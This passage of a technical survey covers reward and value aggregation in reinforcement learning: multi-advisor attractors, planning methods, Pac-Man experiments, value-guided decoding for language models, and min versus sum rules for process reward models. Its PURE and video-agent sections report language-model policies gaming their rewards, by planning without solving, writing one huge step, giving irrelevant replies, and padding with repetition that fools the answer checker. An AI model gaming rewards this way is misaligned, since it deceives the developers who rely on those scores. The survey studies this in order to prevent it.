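| Deliver left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Each component's value for waiting is correct if that component controls the next step. The left component's 0.9 stands for a delivery to the left door after one step, and the right component's 0.9 for a delivery to the right door. The sum counts both deliveries, but the robot can make only one. So it waits, and because the values are the same at the next step, it keeps waiting and never receives a reward.

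*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) derives the condition under which this happens. If the two goals are worth r₁ and r₂, the robot waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂, where γ is the discount factor. It therefore waits at any γ above 0.5 if the rewards are equal, and at any γ above 0.75 if one is three times the other. Adding goals makes the problem worse. With ten equal goals, of which the robot can reach only one, it waits at any γ above 0.1.

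Laroche and colleagues call a state x an attractor if

max over a of Σ wᵢQᵢ(x, a) < γ · Σ wᵢ · max over a of Qᵢ(x, a)

The right side is the summed value of staying in x for one step. The left side is the maximum total over all other actions. It excludes staying because otherwise it could never be smaller than the right side. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.8.

The agent can be stuck even while it moves. If waiting moved the robot at random among several similar places, the robot would keep wandering and never deliver a parcel.

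The example resembles the paradox of Buridan's ass, in which an equally hungry and thirsty donkey dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the donkey but wouldn't help the robot, because waiting scores 0.8 higher than either of the two tied deliveries, so the robot never has to break the tie.

Occasional random moves may not help much either. In another example by Laroche and colleagues, an agent stands in a maze with a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1, and the agent can eat all three. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and has a summed value of 3γ². A step towards any fruit has a summed value of γ + 2γ³, because it brings the agent closer to one fruit and further from the other two. At γ = 0.9, these values are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

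Suppose a random move then takes the agent one step north, right next to a fruit. Eating it has a summed value of 1 + 2γ⁴, or 2.31. Turning back has a summed value of 2.43, so the agent returns to the wall. The components differ only in which fruit should be eaten first, but this difference stops the agent from eating any.

### Ruling attractors out

Attractors can't occur if every component is progressive, which means that for every state x and action a

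Qᵢ(x, a) ≥ γ · max over a′ of Qᵢ(x, a′)

In other words, no action is worse for the component than losing one turn. Adding up this inequality over all components gives the opposite of the attractor condition. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling resources among tasks, where work on one task delays the others but never undoes them. The inequality fails in the robot example because a delivery to the left door ends the shift, which leaves the right component with 0 instead of 0.9. It also fails in most navigation tasks, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

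A low discount factor can also prevent attractors. There are none when γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1), provided that the environment is deterministic, every action can be undone by another, and no reward is negative. With four directions to move in, the limit is 1/3. At that discount factor, a fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.00005 times as much as one next to the agent, so the agent almost ignores distant rewards.

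Neither condition makes the resulting policy optimal. An agent without attractors keeps making progress towards some goal, but it may pursue the goals in a poor order.

### Three ways to predict the later actions

Each component's value depends on an assumption about what chooses the next action. Laroche and colleagues compare three such assumptions. In the formulas, r is the component's immediate reward and x′ is the next state.

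| Method | Value of an action for component i | Guarantee | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | r + γ · max over a′ of Qᵢ(x′, a′) | Each component converges to its own optimal values | Attractors |
| Agnostic | r + γ · average over a′ of Qᵢ(x′, a′) | The sum is the exact value of acting at random | Too much caution near danger |
| Empathic | r + γ · Qᵢ(x′, f(x′)), where f(x′) is the action with the highest total | Optimal if every component sees the full state | No guarantee if components see only part of the state |

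The examples above use **egocentric planning**, in which each component's values are calculated as if the agent will pursue only that component from the next step on.

**Agnostic planning** treats all later actions as equally likely. Every component then predicts the results of the same random policy, so the values add up exactly and attractors disappear. In the example with two doors, waiting has a total value of 0.86 and delivering a parcel has a total of 1, so the robot delivers. Choosing the action with the highest total is guaranteed to do at least as well as acting at random, though that is a weak guarantee.

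The assumption also makes the agent over-cautious. Laroche and colleagues mention a bridge that an agnostic agent would refuse to cross. Suppose the bridge is one step long, with a fall to either side worth −10 and a reward of 1 on the far side. Of the four moves on the bridge, two lead to a fall, one leads across and one leads back, which we count as 0. Ignoring the discount, the average is (−10 − 10 + 1 + 0)/4 = −4.75, so the agent stays off the bridge, although it could cross safely by walking straight ahead.

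**Empathic planning** uses the action that the whole system would choose. In the example, the system's next choice after waiting is a single delivery, so one component gives waiting a value of 0.9 and the other gives it 0. The total is 0.9, which is correct. The proof of optimality is short. If we add up the empathic formulas over all components, the total satisfies

Q(x, a) = r + γ · Q(x′, f(x′)) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)

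where r is now the combined reward and Q(x′, f(x′)) is the maximum because f picks the action with the highest total. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and the optimal value function is its only solution.

Russell and Zimdars had already obtained a similar result with Sarsa, a learning rule that updates each value from the action the system actually takes next. Their arbitrator reaches the globally optimal policy when each component learns locally with Sarsa, but not when each uses local Q-learning, which updates each value from the component's own best action.

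The proof assumes that every component has access to f(x′), the system's next choice. That choice depends on all the components, so it can depend on anything in the full state. If a component's input includes only the robot's position and the left door, it doesn't show whether there is also a parcel for the right door, so the component can't determine which way the robot will go and has to use an estimate of f(x′). Different components then predict different next actions, and their values no longer add up to the value of any one policy. People often split a value function mainly so that each component needs only a small part of the state, so the guarantee is lost in the cases where splitting helps most.

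### Ms. Pac-Man

Despite these problems, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that an imperfect value function an agent can learn may be more useful than a correct one it can't. Their network has a separate output, or head, for each component's value, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. They acknowledge that summing the components' optimal values generally doesn't produce the best policy, but they want simple functions that each depend on a few features of the state.

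The first test of the design used a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits in ten possible places. With the same network, the design learned better than a standard method that predicts only the total reward. It did better when its components learned the values of a random policy than when each learned its own optimal values.

The main test was the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The system gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own component. To value an object, it estimated how well a random policy would do at reaching the object's location and multiplied that estimate by the object's points, or by −1,000 for a dangerous ghost. Learning the estimates for one location involved only around a thousand states, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for the whole game.

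| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier method | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The system received the positions of the objects instead of raw pixels. Van Seijen and colleagues gave a standard method the same kind of input, and it scored only 2,423 and 589, so the input alone doesn't explain the result. But the new system also had other built-in knowledge, such as which location mattered for each component.

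The plain sum didn't produce these scores. With it, the system reached about 10,000 points in training and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values and the agent had trouble finishing the level. A pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost −1,000, so if a step towards the last pellet raises the estimate for a ghost by just 0.01, the added penalty cancels the pellet's value. Early in a level, dozens of pellets together can outweigh that penalty.

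As training improved the estimates, the agent avoided the ghosts more strongly. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the total value of everything edible to run from 0 to 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. The last pellet then influenced the agent's choices about as strongly as a full board had. The relative weight of points and danger now varied with the number of pellets left, so the rule was no longer a fixed weighted sum.

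### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared the three planning methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the game. The maze is an 11 × 11 grid with 76 open positions. At the start of each game, every open position except Pac-Boy's has a 50 percent chance of holding a fruit. Two ghosts move at random. The reward is +1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The game ends when Pac-Boy has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. Pac-Boy has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit component receives only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own fruit is still there.

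| Method | Discount | What the trained agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Went to the centre of the maze and stayed there, moving only to avoid ghosts |
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Ate the nearest fruit first and scored close to the optimum |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Ate most of the fruit but rarely all of it |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Scored close to the optimum, with some trouble finishing the last fruits |

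The first agent had learned to avoid ghosts perfectly, yet it barely outscored a simple linear learner. It could collect fruit, but the summed values were higher for staying in the centre, where it could still go towards any fruit, than for moving towards one.

The guarantee against attractors doesn't cover the second agent, because its discount of 0.4 is above the limit of 1/3 for four moves and the game has negative rewards. It still did well, training slightly faster than the empathic agent and finishing games about 20 turns sooner. Going for the nearest fruit happens to be a good strategy in this maze.

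The low discount became a weakness when the researchers added random noise to each component's reward at every step. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth 0.0003, which noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 easily obscures. At 0.9, the same fruit is worth 0.39. The empathic agent did better with a noise level of 0.1 than the egocentric agent did with 0.01. It also converged in every experiment, although its components saw only part of the state and the theorem no longer applied.

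In a smaller experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce different value functions for a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, using 1,000 examples labelled with the correct values. An agent with the exact egocentric values did much worse than one with the exact optimal values. But the network learned the egocentric values more easily, which explains why they remain tempting. It learned them faster still with a separate output for each component. As the discount approached 1, performance fell sharply because of attractors.

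### Components that follow the current policy

Actor-critic methods are a practical way to keep the components consistent. They train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic) that predicts the results of the current policy. If the critic has one output per component, all the outputs refer to the same policy, so their sum is valid. Training then improves the policy using the sum and updates the component values to match the new policy.

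MacGlashan and colleagues applied this idea to soft actor-critic, a standard method for tasks such as robot control. Their first version did clearly worse than the original. Part of the problem was how the algorithm guards against overestimates, which is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. Taking the lower prediction for each component separately makes the total too low. If one critic predicts 3 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 1 and 3, both predict a total of 4, but the separate minimums add up to 2. Egocentric planning makes the opposite error because it adds separate maximums.

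The fix is to use all the predictions from the critic with the lower total. The researchers also changed the optimiser to limit conflicts between the components' gradients. With both changes, the method did slightly better than the original across eight environments, though its results varied more. Learning component values therefore does little harm to performance, and developers can use the values to diagnose problems.

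MacGlashan and colleagues measure how much a component influences the agent's decisions by removing it from the sum and checking how far the preferred action moves. A component can contribute a large share of the total value and still have almost no influence if its value is nearly the same for every action.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also trains one critic output per reward component and calculates a separate advantage for each. When two components push the policy in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority update instead of adding both updates unchanged.

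*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on three rewards. Using separate value outputs for the three rewards led to better results on all of them than using a single shared output. This result supports learning values separately when they all refer to the same policy, but it doesn't test adding optimal values.

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one module on rewards and another on punishments. Each module has its own values and policy, as in egocentric planning, but a KL term couples the two during learning, so their values are not learned entirely separately.

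### Language models

For language models, a convenient shared policy is the model that developers start from. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, leave this base model unchanged and train a separate value network on its outputs. The network predicts the final reward if the base model finishes the answer. At each step, the method adjusts the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word):

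new probability ∝ π₀(token) · e^(βQ(token))

where π₀ is the base model's probability and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Because the base model is fixed, its values for several rewards add up exactly, and a user can change the weights without retraining.

In summarisation tests with one reward at a time, GPT-4 chose the method's summaries over those of a model trained with proximal policy optimisation about 60 percent of the time. The method's summaries were roughly as good as the best of 128 samples and took at most a sixth of the computation.

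Han and colleagues present the formula as the optimal solution to training with a limit on the KL divergence, but in general it is optimal only if the base model writes everything after the next token. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. After the first opening, half of the base model's continuations score 0 and half score 2. After the second, all of them score 1. Both openings have a value of 1, so the formula leaves their relative probability unchanged. But the adjusted model will also favour the better continuations later on, so at β = 1 the best policy would multiply the first opening's probability relative to the second by about 1.54.

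The base model plays the same role here as the random policy in agnostic planning, though it predicts what comes next far better. It can cause the same over-caution. If the base model often follows a useful opening with something harmful, the safety value of that opening is low, even if the adjusted model would avoid the harm. Exact optimal values would correct for this, but the optimal values for the sum of two rewards generally aren't the sum of the optimal values for each.

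The values of a fixed base model also allow the weights to change in the middle of an answer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The base model writes several candidates for the next block of text.
2. A value function for each objective predicts the final reward if the base model continues from each candidate.
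3. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the weighted total as low as possible for a policy that responds to them in the best way. This moves weight towards the objectives that are doing worst.
4. It adds the candidate with the highest weighted total to the answer and repeats the process.

In tests with up to ten objectives, the method raised the lowest reward more than the alternatives. Adding the value functions within each step is sound because they all refer to the same base model. But the choice of weights, like any rule based on the worst score, depends on whether the objectives have comparable scales.

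Adding value functions may work poorly in practice even when it is exact in theory, because learned value functions are approximations. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that combining the predictions of several value models gave relatively poor control over the balance between objectives. To reduce this problem, its method merges the value models into one network, which then guides text generation.

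*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) provides some evidence that separately trained parts should learn from their joint behaviour. The method trains a policy for each reward and combines the policies when the model writes an answer. One test trained a model with 3 billion parameters to use software tools, and compared training on the combined policy's answers with training each policy on its own answers. Training each policy on its own answers gave the lowest overall accuracy of the variants tested. These parts are policies, not value functions, but the result fits the earlier finding about Sarsa that each part learns better from what the whole system does than from what the part would do alone.

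## Sum or minimum over the steps of a chain of reasoning

A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Let y_t be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. Later steps don't remove an earlier error, so the label of a solution with T steps is the maximum of y₁, …, y_T. If we label correctness instead of error, the maximum becomes a minimum, so a minimum seems the natural way to combine the step scores of a process reward model.

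The argument is exact when the verdicts are certain, in which case the minimum is the same as an all-pass reward. When the scores are probabilities, it points to a product. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the chance that the whole solution is correct is the product of the scores. The minimum is only an upper limit on that chance. Compare two solutions:

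| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Three steps at 0.90, 0.98 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.50 | 2.86 |
| Average | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Geometric mean | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Product | 0.599 | 0.864 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The sum and the minimum favour the long solution, and the other three rules favour the short one.

### What a step score means

Some process reward models learn from human labels. The best-known set is PRM800K, in which people marked the individual steps of model-written solutions. Because such labels are expensive, many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. The score is a value function, since it predicts whether that model will reach the right answer from that step.

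Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the two kinds of score call for different rules. A product or minimum suits scores that give the chance that a step is correct. The other kind gives the chance of finishing correctly after each step, which on a hard problem might be 0.3, then 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The minimum of 0.3 mostly measures how hard the problem was at the start, while the last score takes the whole solution into account.

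Their tests fit this account. The researchers generated eight solutions per problem and kept the top-scoring one. With scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score selected better solutions than the product or minimum. With scorers trained on labels from people or a judge model, the product and minimum did better.

Monte Carlo labels can also hide errors, because the model that completes the solution may correct a mistake and still reach the right answer. Even a strict minimum can then miss the faulty step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when this labelling misplaced the first error, it usually placed it too late. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to look for completions that succeeded only by correcting an earlier step, and then discounts those successes in the labelling.

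### Ranking answers and training a policy

A rule for combining step scores has to meet more requirements in training than in ranking finished answers. In training, it also determines which steps become more likely, and the policy can change its style or the number of steps it writes in response.

An early training comparison gave little support for using the minimum. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the average and minimum did badly. The maximum did best, although it ignores every error as long as one step scores well. All four rules lowered accuracy on the harder MATH problems, while a reward model that scored whole solutions raised it.

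This comparison is weak evidence about the rules. The policy could barely do the tasks. Its accuracy was between 0.5 and 2.6 percent in two side experiments with the product. Batch sizes and learning rates also differed between the rules.

### How PURE assigns credit

The best-known case for the minimum in training comes from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the expected sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), uses the lowest of these rewards instead. If step w has the lowest reward in the solution, the return for step t is

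G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The value of a step is the expected value of this return. The worst step's reward also counts against the steps before it, because they led to it. Steps after it don't affect the minimum, so their return is zero.

PURE needs only one change to existing training code, which is to transform the rewards before the code adds them up:

r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T))

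The fraction is a softmax weight that grows as the reward falls, and the temperature T controls how sharply. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full reward and the rewards for all other steps drop to 0. G_t is the sum of the transformed rewards from step t onwards.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem from a training run, in which the policy had to rotate a complex number around a point. The policy plans its solution in the first three steps and carries it out in the other six. The table leaves out the baseline and the KL penalty, and uses T = 1.

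| Step | Reward | Return with a sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

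With a sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which had high scores. The policy can raise its reward by planning without solving anything. With PURE, all nine steps become less likely, and step 5, the first with an error, has the lowest return.

The main experiments used T = 0.1, which is much closer to a strict minimum. At that setting, the first five steps of this example all have a return of about −0.66, so PURE no longer singles out the first error. Good planning steps can recover from this low return only if they also appear in answers that turn out well.

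### Why a sum pays for extra steps

When every answer has the same components, adding a constant to a component's scores doesn't change the ranking by sum. With chains of reasoning, adding a constant to every step score can change the ranking because the chains differ in length. Adding 0.5 per step adds 5 points to a ten-step solution but only 1.5 to a three-step one. The policy therefore gains by writing more steps if typical steps score above zero, and fewer if they score below zero.

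A sum is therefore safe from padding if extra steps can't earn a positive reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, design the scores this way. Their model estimates h_t, the chance that step t goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right, and the reward for the step is log(1 − h_t). This is never above zero, and the rewards add up to

log(1 − h₁) + … + log(1 − h_T) = log P(the solution is correct)

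The sum is thus the logarithm of the product that the proof argument requires. When the researchers used this reward for reinforcement learning without access to true answers, it was harder to hack than the alternatives they tested, and the policy did about as well as one trained on checked answers.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) uses another kind of step score, the change in a running score from the start of a sentence to its end. With equal weights, the intermediate scores cancel and the sum is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. An extra sentence therefore raises the sum only if it raises the score of the whole answer. PURE's evidence against sums applies to step scores that are often positive, which these two designs avoid.

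### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight answers per problem in each round. One version of the training used only process rewards, a second only a check against the true answer, and a third process rewards plus true answers for a tenth of the problems. Both versions with process rewards used the minimum over the steps. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math problems.

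| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | True answers | Process rewards and a tenth of the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With a sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when it also used true answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30 percent, below the 39.5 percent that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before this training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and it needed about 30 percent as many steps as training on true answers to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 test set.

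The benefit of adding true answers is less clear than the averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain from 49.3 to 53.3 comes from AMC23, where accuracy on only 40 problems rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. The average gain on the other four sets is 0.6 points. All the figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they don't show how a run ended. The experiment also compared the minimum only with a sum, not with an average or a product.

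### Failures of the rule and failures of the scorer

The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues describe four ways in which training went wrong, with different causes:

| What the policy learned | When it happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| To plan without solving | Summed step rewards | The aggregation rule |
| To write one enormous step | A baseline calculated per step | The baseline |
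| To give empty or irrelevant replies | Minimum with process rewards only, from about step 270 | The scorer |
| To repeat itself at great length | Minimum with true answers and doubled process rewards, at step 365 | The answer checker |

The one-step answers came from subtracting a baseline, the average reward per step of the other answers, at every step. Suppose this baseline is 0.1, and a one-step answer and a ten-step answer each have transformed rewards that add up to 0.7. After subtraction, the one-step answer keeps 0.6, while the ten-step answer drops to −0.3. The policy learned to put everything in a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to assess. The researchers avoided this by calculating the baseline per token instead.

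The irrelevant replies included "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for such a sentence can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. A better aggregation rule wouldn't have detected this, because the average, product and minimum of a one-step answer all equal that step's score.

The minimum may still have added some pressure towards short replies, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. If each step's score were drawn uniformly at random between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.90 for one step and 0.82 for nine. An extra step can't raise a product of probabilities either, so the log-probability rewards also depend on a scorer that marks evasive replies down.

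In the fourth case, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the researchers' test couldn't detect. The process reward model also failed to detect the repetition, since its training data contained no such text.

A developer can also limit how long the policy trains on process rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on video-editing agents. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents inspected and reflected so much that 44.1 percent of their attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3 percent when they trained on outcomes alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and kept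 the early guidance.

### Minimum against average in medicine

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compare the minimum with an average, which PURE does not do. They trained language models on unlabelled multiple-choice questions from medical tests. A medical process reward model gave each step a probability of being correct, and the lowest step score became the reward. An answer got zero if the software couldn't extract a final choice from it. This removes the reward for empty replies, but not for a short reply with a guessed choice.

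The researchers then replaced the minimum with the mean and changed nothing else. Training with the minimum had raised accuracy on five-option MedQA questions by 8.5 percentage points over the untrained model. Training with the mean eventually left accuracy 0.9 points below the untrained model, even though the reward had risen to nearly 1.0. The reward based on the minimum levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75.

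Unlike a sum, an average can't grow without limit, but good steps can offset a bad one. If one step scores 0.2 and four score 0.9, the average is 0.76. Five more steps at 0.95 raise the average to 0.855, but the error is still there and the minimum is still 0.2. This explanation fits the results, although the comparison covers only one dataset.

In the same study, training worked better than ranking for one model and worse for another. With Llama-3.1-8B, using the scorer to pick the best of 16 answers averaged 70.0 percent accuracy across four datasets. After training on the minimum, a plain majority vote among 16 answers reached 74.9 percent without the scorer. With Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, picking the best answer worked better, at 63.3 percent against 61.4. Fan, Pu and colleagues suggest that a weak policy can sometimes produce a good answer by chance but can't learn to do so reliably.

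### Choosing among finished answers

The choice of rule matters much less when the answers are fixed. Ding and colleagues tested four rules on eight candidate answers per problem, using two versions of their process reward model. In a weighted vote, each candidate adds its score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

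| Rule | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Vote weighted by the minimum | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Highest last score | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| Vote weighted by the last score | 69.3% | 69.3% |

A plain majority vote scored 68.7 percent. The weighted vote can correct a scorer that overrates one bad solution. Suppose three solutions reach the answer 12 with minimums of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and a fourth reaches 15 with a minimum of 0.9. Choosing the solution with the highest minimum gives 15, but adding the minimums for each answer, as the weighted vote does, gives 12 by 1.4 to 0.9. The weighted vote's advantage over the minimum alone is only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and on the hardest problems it did worse with the larger training set, at 46.7 percent against 47.7.

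Weighted voting improved accuracy more in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), which used 64 solutions per problem and a small scorer that takes the policy's internal states as input. On the HMMT-25 competition problems, one model's accuracy rose from 65.0 percent with a plain majority vote to 71.7 percent with votes weighted by that scorer. This supports weighting votes by a step scorer, but it isn't specific evidence for using the minimum over steps.

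The rules often agree partly because the lowest score may be the last one. Four of the open process reward models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these models behaved much like reward models that judge only the answer.

Several 2026 results favour other rules, usually by small margins:

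- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last score matched or beat the product for three policies when each wrote eight answers per problem. The averages were 40.7 against 40.6 percent, 24.7 against 23.7, and 42.1 for both.
- *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also uses the last score, and its model had the highest average accuracy of those compared. That result covers the whole method and doesn't isolate the rule.
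- For problems that combine images and text, the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules in *Grounding the Score* (2026).

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested stability instead of accuracy. In pools of 32 solutions, Zheng deleted a step from one solution, rescored it, replaced another candidate with the edited version and checked whether the top choice changed. The top choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and dataset, by 9.6 percentage points on average. It also changed more often on average with the product than with the minimum or the last score. Removing a step with a score of 0.8 raises the product by 25 percent if the other scores stay the same, even if the deletion leaves a gap in the argument.

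This instability barely affected accuracy. With a Qwen scorer and unedited solutions, the product and the geometric mean each picked a correct answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product picked 372 correct answers and the geometric mean picked 369. But the two chose different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems.

Final-answer accuracy can also understate how well a strict rule works. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers and found that many contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems. Rejecting such a solution is correct, but it may lower the minimum's accuracy score if the solution chosen instead has the wrong answer. Developers who care about valid reasoning need to check the steps as well as the answers.

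### A softer minimum

Jia and colleagues found that a strict minimum can also work poorly for training the scorer. They wanted to learn step scores from labels that mark only whether the final answer is right. In preliminary tests, they took the maximum of the predicted error probabilities, which corresponds to the minimum of the correctness scores. The scorer soon made useful predictions only at the last step, where its input included the complete solution, and gave every earlier step a trivial score.

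They solved this by weighting each error probability p_t by e^(p_t/α) and taking the weighted average. If correctness is 1 − p_t, the relative weights are the same as in PURE's transform, with α in place of T. Every step then receives some training signal, and steps with likely errors count more.

The best amount of softening varied. In the main experiments, α was 1, which makes the rule fairly close to an average. If the last of ten steps has an error probability of 1 and the rest have 0, the combined error is 0.23, compared with 0.1 for an average and 1 for a maximum. In another test, which used human labels from PRM800K, the best α was 0.2, which gives 0.94 in the same example. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, the softened rule had the highest average score of the methods that learn without human step labels. With the larger of two base models, it scored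 40.2, against 38.1 for the next best.

### When later steps repair earlier errors

The proof argument assumes that errors are never corrected. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 in step 3, corrects the result to 56 in step 5 and reaches the right answer. If step 3 scores 0.05, taking the minimum ranks this solution below a wrong one whose lowest step score is 0.3. PURE would also discourage the steps up to the error and give the correction in step 5 a return of zero.

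*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling each step after a mistake as incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. With these labels, a scorer can recognise the repair, but step 3 is still wrong, so the minimum stays low. A developer would have to leave withdrawn steps out of the minimum, or use the last step's score. Jia and colleagues exclude self-correction from their main definition and handle it separately.

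Successful repairs may be less common than the many second thoughts in long chains of reasoning suggest. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer and found that the models mostly confirm that answer and rarely change it. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through long reasoning, found that later solutions more often left an earlier error uncorrected, or only appeared to correct it, than the first solution did. Taking the minimum rightly lowers the scores of those solutions. But *First Try Matters* counts only reflection after a candidate answer, so it doesn't show how often models correct a slip before reaching one, as in the example.

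## Checklist rewards: what changes when only the aggregation changes

A proof fails if one step is wrong, but an answer to a patient can miss several checklist items and still be useful. Some items matter far more than others, though, and the aggregation rule determines whether a policy can make up for missing an important item by satisfying others. Developers can change how a rubric reward combines a judge model's verdicts without changing the criteria, so rubrics are good for testing the effect of aggregation alone.

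### Separate verdicts or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two rules. In **explicit aggregation**, the judge passes or fails the answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average of the verdicts:

R = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe common mistakes, had a weight of 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the mistake. In **implicit aggregation**, the judge reads the whole list with its importance labels and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, without a formula for weighing the criteria.

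One of their medical questions shows how compensation works under explicit aggregation. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has seven criteria whose weights add up to 5.3. Suppose one answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data, notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution, but then recommends all 780. It passes criteria worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so its reward is 0.38. Another answer only recommends 150 over four hours. It passes the dose criterion and avoids the pitfall, which gives it 1.9 points and a reward of 0.36, slightly less than the answer that recommends five times the safe dose.

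Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond are over a judge that rated answers without a rubric, so they measure the value of having a rubric, not the advantage of implicit over explicit aggregation.

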